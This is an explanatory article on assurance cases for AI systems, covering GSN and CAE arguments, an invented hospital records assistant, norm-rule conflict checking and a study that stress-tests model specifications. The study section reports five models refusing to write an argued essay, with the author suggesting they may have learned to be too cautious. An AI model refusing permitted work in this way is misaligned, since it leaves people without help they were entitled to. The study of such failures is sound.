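# Assurance cases for AI systems: how policies, ontologies and explanations support justified confidence

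## What assurance cases, policies, ontologies and explanations are

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Operators in nuclear power, offshore oil and rail began writing safety cases decades ago. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, now recommends the method for artificial intelligence (AI) in *Argument-based assurance cases*, and *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for the US Department of Defense.

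The argument in an assurance case for an AI system relies on policies, ontologies and explanations. A policy states what the system should do, and an ontology defines the terms the policy uses. Explanations give people the system's reasons for its decisions.

The usual definition of an assurance case comes from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of engineers. It defines a case as a "reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment, so a sound case for a heart monitor on a hospital ward does not justify using the monitor in a helicopter. For AI systems, Kapusta and colleagues add that the system must achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its lifecycle, because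 retraining or a change in its inputs can alter its behaviour once it is in use.

### Test reports, certificates and checklists

A test report is one item of evidence in an assurance case. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) gives the example of a claim that a piece of software is correct. The test results support that claim only alongside an account of how the engineers chose the tests and how much the tests covered, and version records confirming that the tested software is the software in use.

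When failures have to be very rare, testing must be supplemented by an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of airliners, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours of flight. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and the engineers know nothing else about it, the best prediction is roughly an even chance of another *n* hours without failure. Establishing the airliner figure by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Manufacturers get aircraft certified because they also have good prior reasons to think the design is free of serious faults, which they can set out in an assurance case.

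A certificate records a decision to accept a system. The decision may be based on an assurance case, but the certificate does not contain the reasons. British rail law distinguished a safety case from the decision to accept it. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* had separate provisions for preparing, revising, conforming to and accepting a safety case.

Checklists are the more serious alternative, because they can work very well. Civil aviation relies on DO-178C, a set of guidelines with 71 objectives for the most critical airborne software. DO-178C lacks a stated argument for why meeting those objectives should be enough. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, tried to reconstruct that argument for the seven objectives on a program's high-level requirements. Trying to write the argument down revealed a discrepancy in one of two objectives that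 together seemed to ensure that the software requirements include everything the wider system needs and nothing else. The title of the objective that should rule out unneeded requirements implies tracing in one direction, but its text suggests tracing in the opposite direction.

Rushby notes that nobody has traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software as such, and he does not set out to criticise DO-178C. He worries about systems that differ from those the committee has experience with, and AI is an obvious candidate. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes every departmental check. The security testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Each group completes its own list, but neither asks whether a doctored image in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. An argument for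 the overall claim that the robot is safe would have given somebody a reason to ask.

### The parts of an argument

The two widely used notations for assurance cases are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which comes from the University of York, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which comes from Adelard, a London consultancy. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) still treats them as the standard pair. Both notations show an argument as a diagram of boxes and arrows, though the same argument can be written equally well in ordinary prose.

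SCSC's standard has an example about an unnamed control system, which goes roughly like this. The system is acceptably safe to operate, given its defined operating role, for two reasons. The first is that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every hazard they identified. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design, shows that hazard 1 no longer exists. A fault tree analysis, which works out how component failures could combine, puts hazard 2 below one chance in a million per year and hazard 3 below one in a thousand. All of this assumes that the engineers found every hazard. The second reason is that they developed the software with a rigour that fits the hazards, to safety integrity level (SIL) 4 for the primary protection system and SIL 2 for the secondary one.

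GSN has six main elements, and every one of them occurs in that argument.

| GSN element | What it holds | In the control-system example | Nearest CAE counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The control system is acceptably safe to operate | Claim |
| Strategy | How the lower goals support the higher one | Argue over each identified hazard | Argument |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | The fault tree analysis | Evidence |
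| Context | Scope, definitions, background | The system's operating role | Explanatory text within the claim |
| Assumption | A statement left without support on purpose | The engineers have identified all hazards | A claim without support |
| Justification | A reason for choosing a goal or strategy | The division into SIL 4 and SIL 2 is correct and complete | Reasons attached to the argument |

Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of". No goal may support itself, even indirectly. Anyone who places two goals under a third is claiming that the truth of the lower two is sufficient for the truth of the higher one. It is up to the reader to judge whether it is. SCSC says that documenting an argument in GSN does not make it true. The notation does let people see where to object. In the control-system example, a reviewer could reasonably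 ask why SIL 2 is enough for the secondary system, and the authors would then need to answer.

GSN and CAE differ mostly in emphasis, with GSN concentrating on the shape of the whole argument and CAE on the reasons for each step. GSN allows an author to connect a goal directly to its subgoals without a strategy, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* permits the same shortcut where the intended audience already understands the approach. Rushby thinks this is dangerous because readers then fill in the missing reason themselves and may do so differently.

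CAE addresses this with the side-claim, a statement of why the lower claims are enough to establish the claim above them. For the control system, it might read "the identified hazards are all the hazards there are". The GSN example contains nearly the same sentence, but as an assumption, so nobody has to support it. As a side-claim, it needs evidence, and it is surely one of the hardest claims to support. Authors are tempted to leave side-claims out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often does so for brevity, with a warning that a real case would have to detail and justify them. In Rushby's (2024) summary of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the method, a step of the argument usually has a side-claim. Assurance 2.0 also adds a search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt some part of the case.

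### From reactors to machine learning

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases after the Windscale accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. Rushby, the main source for this history, describes the early ones as narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, the UK was considering an American type of reactor with a computer-based shutdown system. Engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument from evidence to goals. In the offshore oil industry, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and Barrell (1992) records the authorities' commitment to require them of operators. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, though a before-and-after figure cannot separate the effect of safety cases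 from that of other changes. Rail followed with regulations in 1994, but the rail regulator ORR explains that later rules replaced the rail safety case regime with a consolidated set of safety regulations. Three York researchers reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument. GSN, which began in a York research project in the early 1990s and drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument, was developed to address this problem. As engineers applied the method to security, environmental harm and general dependability, the term "safety case" widened into "assurance case".

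*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) later proposed that AI developers use CAE to support claims about their systems. The classical method is hard to apply to machine learning because it relies on a series of documents. Engineers write requirements, derive a specification from them and build a program to the specification, so they can check each step against the one before. In machine learning, developers train a network by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until it performs well on examples, and then, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, they hope that it will work on similar ones. Often no full specification exists to verify the result against. Nobody has written down the correct answer to every question a person might ask a language model, and reading the weights does not reveal what the model will answer.

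Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers cannot understand AI components as completely as critical systems normally require. They prefer to trust those components as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards that engineers can verify by conventional means. The alternative is to justify trust in the AI component itself through testing, analysis and restrictions on what it may do, and they accept that in practice most systems will need some of both.

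### Policy, ontology and explanation

A stated policy is a written rule or principle that a system is supposed to follow, such as a law, an organisation's rule, or a developer's specification of how a model should behave. For example, US aviation regulations require that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", and that no single failure bring one about. The regulations don't define "extremely improbable", but Rushby explains that an advisory circular defines it as so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Without the circular, a manufacturer and a regulator could accept the same rule but disagree about whether an aircraft met it.

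An ontology explicitly defines the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, usually in a form that software can read. OntoGSN, which the German research institute fortiss publishes online, is an ontology of assurance arguments. In it, a goal is a kind of GSN element, a context is a kind of reference to an artefact, and a defeater is a goal or solution that can be linked to any part of an argument by the relation "challenges". A program can use these definitions to list every goal that somebody has challenged.

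An explanation is an account of why a system made a particular decision or behaves as it does. Suppose a bank's credit system turns down an applicant and gives as its reason that her income is below the bank's threshold. The explanation is faithful if the income figure in fact produced the refusal, but it could also be a plausible story about a decision made in some other way. Kapusta and colleagues want explanations for practical reasons: military operators may be reluctant to rely on a recommendation whose rationale nobody can state, engineers find unexplained failures hard to diagnose, and a user who sees a bad reason can stop before acting on the recommendation.

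An assurance case is also a kind of explanation, which can cause confusion. The ICO presents assurance cases as a way to organise what it calls "process-based explanation", an account of how the developers built and governed a system. The organisation using the system can then summarise this account for the people its decisions affect. This kind of explanation covers why people may rely on the system at all, while the bank's explanation to the applicant covers one refusal. A system can have either kind without the other. Passengers have excellent grounds to rely on flight control software, although it provides no explanation of its outputs. A chatbot can produce a fluent reason for every answer even when nobody has shown that the answers are any good.

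### An invented hospital assistant

The following example is invented. A hospital gives its staff an assistant, a language model with access to the patient records. A nurse or doctor types a request in ordinary words, such as "latest blood results for the man in bed 12", and the assistant either shows the record or declines and gives a reason. The hospital has written one rule for it: *show a patient's record only to staff treating that patient, except in an emergency.*

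Some requests to see a patient's record are easy to decide. The surgeon who will repair Mr Okafor's hernia tomorrow may see his record, and a porter who happens to live next door to him may not. It is less clear whether the pharmacist who checks his prescriptions but has never met him is treating him, or whether a situation counts as an emergency because a junior doctor types that it is, with nobody else there to confirm it.

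The rule clearly covers other requests but gives bad results. The surgeon is treating Mr Okafor for a hernia, so the rule lets her read his psychiatric notes from twenty years ago, which are irrelevant to the hernia. The infection-control nurse isn't treating any patients, so the rule stops her from finding out who shared a ward with a measles patient.

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, the hospital would put a simple conventional program between the assistant and the records. The program would check the duty rota and block any request from someone who is not on it for that patient. This seems wise, and it would stop the porter. It would help much less with the pharmacist or the doubtful emergency, because those cases require judgement.

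The hospital needs to justify two separate claims about the assistant. The compliance claim is that the assistant follows the stated policy. The adequacy claim is that following the policy is enough for the assistant to do the right thing. Engineers have long used a similar division. Rushby breaks assurance into four claims: the requirements satisfy the customer's intent, the assumptions correctly describe the world, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the implementation satisfies the specification. Adequacy corresponds to the claim about intent, and compliance covers the claims about specification and implementation. For a language model with no full specification, those last two merge into one long step from the rule to the behaviour. Compliance and adequacy both depend on assumptions about the world, such as that the duty rota is up to date.

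Compliance and adequacy also require different evidence. Compliance depends on what the assistant does, which the hospital can observe. Adequacy depends on what patients, clinicians and the law want from a records system. Rushby describes such intent as a psychological or institutional phenomenon, for which the evidence is mostly a record of how people drew out the requirements and checked them for oversights. Compliance is easier to measure, but it isn't enough, because an assistant that obeyed the hospital's rule perfectly would still give the surgeon the psychiatric notes. In aviation, investigators have traced some incidents to faulty software requirements, and none of the serious ones to software that failed to meet its requirements.

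## From a written policy to claims that can be tested

The rule in the invented hospital example is a single sentence: *show a patient's record only to staff treating that patient, except in an emergency.* A tester can't do much with it yet, because the sentence makes several demands at once and leaves others unstated. Somebody at the hospital has to work out whom the rule binds, what it requires, forbids or permits, which conditions and exceptions apply, and what happens when it meets another rule. The answers become claims about the assistant. (The details that follow are invented too.)

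The sentence has no subject, but the hospital wrote it for the assistant. This case therefore does not cover a nurse who reads a record aloud to a visitor, though she may be breaking some other rule.

The word "only" makes the rule a prohibition. Taken literally, it forbids the assistant to show records to anyone except the treating staff but doesn't require it to show them to the treating staff, so an assistant that refused every request would comply. The hospital needs the assistant to do more than that, and decides that treating staff must get the record when they ask. It writes this decision into the case because a reviewer couldn't infer it from the rule.

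The phrase "except in an emergency" doesn't specify who is exempt from the prohibition. Read broadly, it would let the porter look up his neighbour's record while a resuscitation team works in the next bay, so the hospital limits the exception to clinical staff. Another rule lets employees who are also patients have their records sealed, so that only one named doctor may open them. If a different doctor is treating such a patient and asks for the record, the first rule allows access, the second forbids it, and neither has priority. The hospital decides that the seal takes priority except in an emergency.

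That leaves four claims:

- **Refusal.** Outside an emergency, the assistant shows a record only to clinical staff treating the patient. In an emergency, it shows a record only to clinical staff.
- **Access.** The assistant shows an unsealed record to staff treating the patient whenever they ask.
- **Emergency.** In an emergency, the assistant shows any record, sealed or not, to any clinical staff who ask.
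- **Priority.** Outside an emergency, the assistant shows a sealed record only to the named doctor.

The side-claim is that these four together cover the rule. For unsealed records, the hospital can check this by listing every possible request.

| Who asks | No emergency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical staff treating the patient | Show | Show |
| Other clinical staff | Refuse | Show |
| Anyone else | Refuse | Refuse |

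Each cell has exactly one answer, but the side-claim also assumes that the assistant can tell which cell a request belongs in. When a junior doctor types that there is an emergency and nobody else is there to confirm it, the assistant has only the typed message to go on. The hospital therefore adds a fifth claim and rewords the others to match. The new claim is that the assistant treats a declared emergency as real and alerts the duty manager at once. The need for this claim was not apparent from the original sentence, and emerged when somebody tried to justify the side-claim.

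*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that exceptions are easy to split wrongly when "unless" is read as the logical "or". Let *p* stand for "the assistant withholds the record", *q* for "the person asking is treating the patient" and *r* for "there is an emergency". The hospital's rule is then *p* ∨ *q* ∨ *r*: at least one of the three must be true. Someone who wants one claim per exception might write "withhold unless treating" and "withhold unless emergency", which together give (*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ (*p* ∨ *r*). This is not equivalent to the original rule, because it lets the assistant show records only to treating staff *and* only during emergencies. If the surgeon treating Mr Okafor asks for his record when there is no emergency, the original rule allows the assistant to show it, but "withhold unless emergency" forbids it.

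### The five building blocks

CAE provides standard steps, called "blocks", for connecting a claim to whatever supports it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists five, all of which the hospital needs: concretion, decomposition, substitution, calculation and evidence incorporation.

Concretion gives part of a claim a more precise definition. For example, "The assistant follows the record rule" becomes "version 4 of the assistant, answering typed requests from ward terminals, follows the record rule as the hospital interpreted it in May, with at most one wrongful disclosure per 100,000 unauthorised requests". Someone then has to justify the limit of one per 100,000. The word "show" also needs a more precise definition. If the porter asks about Mr Okafor and the assistant replies that it can't discuss his psychiatric notes, it has displayed no record, but the porter has learned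 that the notes exist.

Decomposition divides a claim into parts, as the hospital did with its rule. This step includes the side-claim that the parts cover the whole claim.

Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. The hospital doesn't want testers trying to extract real records, so it tests a copy of the assistant loaded with made-up patient records. The side-claim is that the live assistant behaves like the copy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes substitution as the step that turns something measured into something useful. The justification often comes from a theory outside the argument, and the case must then show that the theory is appropriate and that the engineers applied it soundly. The hospital would need a theory of why the made-up records are realistic enough, because a model that behaves well with tidy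 fictional records may behave differently with thirty years of scanned letters.

Calculation derives one value from others. Suppose the assistant wrongly agrees to 1 in 100 unauthorised requests, and the simple program that checks the duty rota fails to block 1 in 1,000 of them. If the two fail independently, 1 unauthorised request in 100,000 gets past both, which meets the target. The side-claim is that the failures are independent. It would be false if both relied on the same out-of-date rota, because a nurse who moved wards last week would get past both every time.

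Evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence that directly supports it. The test log directly supports the claim that the copy agreed to 20 of 2,000 unauthorised requests, but not any claim about next year's requests.

The blocks also separate deductive steps from inductive ones, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes. The multiplication is deductive because its result must be right if the two rates are right and independent. Moving from 2,000 test requests to all future requests is inductive, so it could fail even if everyone did their job properly. A reviewer with limited time should spend most of it on the inductive steps.

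### Obeying the rule and doing the right thing

All of this supports only the compliance claim. The adequacy claim, that the policy itself is good enough, needs a separate argument. Research on a care robot shows how either claim can be true while the other is false.

SLEEC rules are named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are meant to capture. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users can turn a principle into such a rule. Its example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, fetching ingredients for a pasta dish and calling for support if the person falls. The principle of respect for autonomy is too abstract for a robot to act on, so the researchers chose the user's assent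 as a stand-in and matched it to the robot's ability to ask and recognise the answer.

A SLEEC rule has a fixed form: *when* an event happens, *then* the robot must (or must not) do something, possibly within a time limit, *unless* some condition holds, in which case it does something else. The form makes authors answer most of the questions the hospital had to ask about its sentence. The robot is always the party bound. The language can require an action or forbid it, but it permits one only by having no rule that applies, so nobody can leave it vague whether "may" means "must". When several exceptions hold at once, the outermost one takes effect. (The SLEEC literature calls these exceptions "defeaters", which are not the defeaters of Assurance 2.0.)

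When someone is on the floor, the robot's original rule was to call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person did not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. An unconscious person can't assent, so this seemingly respectful exception stops the robot from calling anyone when the user falls and blacks out. The robot complies with its rule, but the rule is inadequate. Calinescu and colleagues repair it so that the ban on calling applies only when the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs the added ability to ask "Are you okay?" and notice that no reply comes.

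The opposite failure appears in a design for the same robot. The engineers had inadvertently let it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. A verification tool found a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the call for help goes out after five minutes instead of four, although the user has assented. The repaired rule would have been good enough here, but the robot breaks it, so the engineers have to change the design, whereas the blackout problem required a change to the rule. If the assurance case had only the claim "the robot behaves acceptably in a fall", the engineers could not tell from it which repair they needed.

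*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of how intensive-care nurses give drugs by drip. The standard procedure requires a written prescription first, but an emergency may leave no time for one, or a busy doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI system that required a prescription in the electronic record would follow the procedure more closely than the staff do, but it would delay urgent drugs for some patients. Anyone arguing for adequacy therefore needs to know how people actually work, which the policy document may not show.

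### Searching a set of rules for conflicts and gaps

Some faults in a policy can be found before anyone builds the system. The fall rule could also conflict with the rule that the robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the user falls and does not assent to a call, and the alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must now call within two minutes, but the ban on calling has three minutes left, so no design could obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. This works for any timing, because the ban can then block at most one of the two minutes allowed for the call.

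Software can look for such problems. One program, described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), translates the rules into first-order logic and then uses a solver to check whether any sequence of events fits a given description. To test whether a rule is redundant, it searches for a sequence that breaks that rule while obeying all the others. If there isn't one, the other rules already imply it. The main problems the program looks for would all occur in the invented hospital.

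| Problem | What it means | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Obeying one rule means breaking another | A new rule gives patients their own record on request, but patients are not staff |
| Redundancy | The other rules already imply this one | "Do not show records to porters" |
| Insufficiency | A system can obey every rule and still do something the stakeholders listed as harmful | The hernia surgeon reads psychiatric notes from twenty years ago |
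| Over-restrictiveness | No system that obeys the rules can do something the stakeholders need | The infection-control nurse can't find out who shared a ward with a measles patient |

Conflicts can involve more than two rules. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give an abstract example in which event A must lead to B within five hours, B must lead to C within five hours, and A rules out C for ten hours. Any two of these rules can be followed together, at least if the timing is right, but once A happens, it is impossible to follow all three. A conflict that arises whenever a rule applies is "vacuous", and one that needs a particular history, such as a fall followed by a smoke alarm, is "situational". *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes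 a situational conflict in a health monitor. A patient restricts her consent to tracking while the system is already tracking her outdoors, so the system must stop to respect her consent but continue to meet its monitoring goal.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial of the method. It covers nine systems, including care robots, a drone that treats diseased trees and software that checks whether a driver is paying attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams. The teams reviewed the rules by hand and agreed on them before running the checker, which took less than a minute per system.

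The checker still found many issues. The paper's summary gives a total of 62, but its breakdown by type adds up to 68: 38 insufficiencies, 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restriction. Six further warnings were spurious. Most of the genuine problems were gaps, where a system could follow every rule and still do something the team had wanted to prevent. Accordingly, the teams added 52 rules and deleted only 9 in their repairs. All the experts were co-authors of the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the people who built the tool. The results are still fairly good evidence that careful people who agree on a set of rules will miss problems in it.

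A clean result is weaker evidence, because the checker is designed to detect only some situational conflicts and can find a gap only if somebody has written down the harm to look for. It also misses conflicts that depend on what the words mean. Feng, Marsso and colleagues give the example of a device that must both mute notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low. The checker finds no conflict because it treats "mute notifications" and "send a warning" as unrelated symbols.

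They asked a language model to suggest how the terms in the same nine systems were related. It suggested 103 relations, of which the human experts accepted 53. With those added, the checker found 13 new problems: seven redundancies and six vacuous conflicts. The original trial had found no vacuous conflicts, so six rules that nobody could have followed had passed both the human review and the first automated check. The hospital risks the same mistake until its software includes how "treating" relates to other terms.

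Writing rules thoroughly can itself create conflicts. One pair of experts worked systematically through everything a robot could do and wrote 57 rules, with more than thirty conflicts and redundancies among them. Another pair, working without a method on a different system, wrote a smaller set with none, but left out many of the system's capabilities. A policy may be free of conflicts only because it doesn't cover very much. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they list when a set of rules is sufficient as an open problem.

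### When the policy is a principle

The SLEEC method works when people can agree on concrete rules, but many policies are deliberately general. Habli and colleagues trace British safety cases to a change in regulation, where the regulator sets a goal and lets the operator decide how to meet it, because detailed rules would fall behind a fast-changing industry. "AI systems should be fair" is such a goal. No test can check it directly, so an argument has to connect it to claims that can be tested.

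An argument pattern is a reusable template for an assurance argument. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers one for the claim that using a particular system would be ethically acceptable in its intended context. It takes four principles from medical ethics: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding unjustified harm) and respect for human autonomy. A fifth principle, transparency, supports these four by providing the information people need to judge whether the system meets them.

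The pattern's top claim is that using a system is ethically acceptable, meaning that the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The word "reasonably" matters because somebody will object to almost anything. A claim about justice supports the top claim: benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall equitably across everyone affected. Three tables support the justice claim by listing who benefits, who bears which risks, and whose choices the system restricts.

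Porter and colleagues work through an imagined robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main station to places within a five-mile-wide area. For each group that benefits, the assurance case must establish what kind of benefit it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to that group. Some of the claims are then specific enough to test. Someone can check whether pedestrians in the area are safer by collecting accident figures, including after the launch, and whether passengers value the convenience through a survey or consultation.

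The tables can also reveal problems that a general discussion of fairness would miss. In Habli and colleagues' summary of the pattern, the claims under justice include that no group bears risks without any benefit. Porter and colleagues list local human taxi drivers among those at risk from the service, but not among those who benefit. An assurance case for the robo-taxis would have to show what will be done for the drivers, or explain why they have no reasonable objection to losing their income.

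Porter and colleagues respond to Munn, who calls AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. They reply that their pattern defines its contested terms, has a place for arguing about trade-offs, and may gain force as regulators adopt ethical frameworks. This answers the charge of meaninglessness better than the charge of toothlessness, because a template can't compel a company to fill it in honestly. They don't claim that the pattern settles ethical questions or that anyone could apply it mechanically. It identifies the judgements people have to make, and two competent groups could still disagree when completing it for the same robo-taxi.

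Other researchers have addressed one property at a time. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) extends argument-based assurance from safety to ethical claims, and the Alan Turing Institute has developed separate patterns for fairness and explainability. A single property is easier to measure. In the invented hospital, a fairness claim might be that the assistant does not wrongly refuse agency nurses more often than permanent ones. This could easily be false, because agency nurses change wards constantly and the rota is updated late. An explainability claim might be that a nurse who gets a refusal can tell from the reason whom to call next. With separate patterns, however, nobody has to weigh the properties against each other. The hospital could make refusals fairer by loosening the rota check for everyone, but patients would lose some privacy. Porter and colleagues' combined pattern requires someone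 to justify that trade-off.

Habli and colleagues connect the ethical argument to the engineering in their BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument. The ethics argument, largely as Porter and colleagues designed it, is at the top. It is above an argument about the safety of the whole system in its surroundings, and an argument about the AI model itself is at the bottom. The model argument has one version for models trained for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues object to the common practice of arguing about a model in isolation because, they say, a model causes harm only through the system and the society around it.

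The example of a satellite that detects wildfires shows how engineers can turn a general aim into numerical requirements that a tester can check. The engineers identify two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to one that doesn't exist. For missed fires, they require the detection service to locate an active wildfire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. For false alarms, they require it to do no worse than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month.

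The numbers also make the adequacy claim easier to dispute. A system that finds 95% of fires meets the requirement but misses one in twenty. Whether that is good enough depends on which fires it misses, and a fire chief might reasonably want a stricter figure near towns. The limit on false alarms is instead based on what people tolerate now, which makes sense only if they are right to tolerate it.

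### Specifications of model behaviour

Developers of general-purpose language models write policies for the models' behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They publish these documents and also use them in training, so "the model follows its specification" is an obvious candidate for the top compliance claim in an assurance case. The documents mix specific rules with broad principles and have to cover nearly anything a person might type.

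Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how well such a document determines what a model should do. They started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had observed in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models wrote requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, so doing the task as asked competes with giving sound business advice. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly leans towards one of the two values. They produced more than 410,000 scenarios and based their main analysis on a varied subset of about 300,000.

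Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Disagreement was measured by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and taking the larger of the two. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

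The twelve models come from companies with different specifications, so disagreement among them reveals little about any one specification. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at five OpenAI models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which they considered the only detailed specification then public. (Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026.) Three models from different companies served as judges. Each received the full Model Spec, a request and an answer, and ruled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The majority ruling stood, and an "ambiguous" ruling counted as a failure.

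| Scenarios (1,000 of each) | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random trade-offs | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When the researchers sorted scenarios by how much the five OpenAI models disagreed, the share in which all five failed to comply with the specification rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. They attribute much of this to the specification itself. If five models try very different approaches and none complies, perhaps no answer could comply. Their examples include requests for information that has legitimate research uses but could also do harm. Refusing breaks the principle of assuming users have good intentions, and answering breaks the safety principles.

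This inference is plausible but not certain. The five models come from one company and probably share some training methods, so they could share a fault unrelated to the wording. In one scenario, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count the refusals as violations because the Model Spec has a principle that no topic is off limits, though they see a tension with its principles on factual accuracy. Someone else might conclude that the models had simply learned to be too cautious. Either way, agreement among models is poor evidence that they comply.

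The judges provide better evidence of ambiguity, because they only had to read the document and apply it. Over 5,000 answers, one judge found problems in 48.1% and the other two in about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. One judge found no false statements and passed it, but another decided that leaving out well-established science breaks the requirement to be factually accurate. People would probably disagree about this case too. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the text rather than carelessness.

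In an assurance case, the claim "the model follows the specification" is too vague to be true or false until it specifies the model, the version of the document (since developers revise them), the kinds of request, and the method of judging. The method can change the result a lot. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, for the same answers to the same requests. A reported compliance rate therefore means little unless the developer also names the judges and the voting rule. Going from "the judges approve" to "the model complies" also requires a side-claim that the judges read the document correctly.

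A second consequence is that decomposing the specification into one claim per provision isn't enough, even if the model satisfies each provision in ordinary requests. The side-claim that these add up to following the whole document would fail wherever two provisions demand incompatible things. Testing more answers won't fix this, but the author can get the developer to state which provision wins, as the hospital did with its sealed records, or exclude those requests from the claim and say so.

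The researchers built every scenario to force a trade-off, which most chatbot requests don't involve, so the percentages don't measure failure rates in everyday use. The version of the Model Spec dates from 2025, and none of the models is newer than that. But the method also works for newer ones, and a developer could run it on a draft specification to find the passages that need rewriting.

Even a perfect score would not settle the adequacy claim. In one scenario, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested lawful ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed every answer, although a frightened person would have found some far more useful than others.

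The invented hospital can run a small version of this experiment before it tests the assistant. It gives three experienced ward managers the same fifty requests and asks them which ones the rule allows. Suppose they agree about the surgeon and the porter but disagree about the pharmacist, who checks Mr Okafor's prescriptions but has never met him. The assistant's responses to the pharmacist's requests then can't count for or against the compliance claim until the hospital decides what "treating" means.

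## Using an ontology to define the terms in a claim

Until the hospital decides what "treating" means, people working on its assurance case can use the word differently without noticing. (The hospital and its staff are still invented.) Suppose the case contains this argument:

1. Everyone to whom the assistant shows Mr Okafor's record is treating him.
2. Everyone who is treating him needs his record.
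3. Therefore, everyone to whom the assistant shows his record needs it.

The argument is invalid because "treating" means different things in its two premises. The tester who supported claim 1 counted a nurse as treating Mr Okafor if the duty rota listed her for him, and the rota lists the whole shift for every patient on the ward. The ward manager who supported claim 2 meant the people who take part in his care. Each claim is true in the sense its author intended, but the conclusion is false because a nurse who spends her shift at the other end of the ward can open his record without needing it.

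This is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses within an argument. The Fallacy Files calls this variety "ambiguous middle", in which a single word stands for two of an argument's four terms. Software that checks only the argument's form will miss it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, informal fallacies depend on the content of the reasoning, so examining its logical form usually doesn't reveal them.

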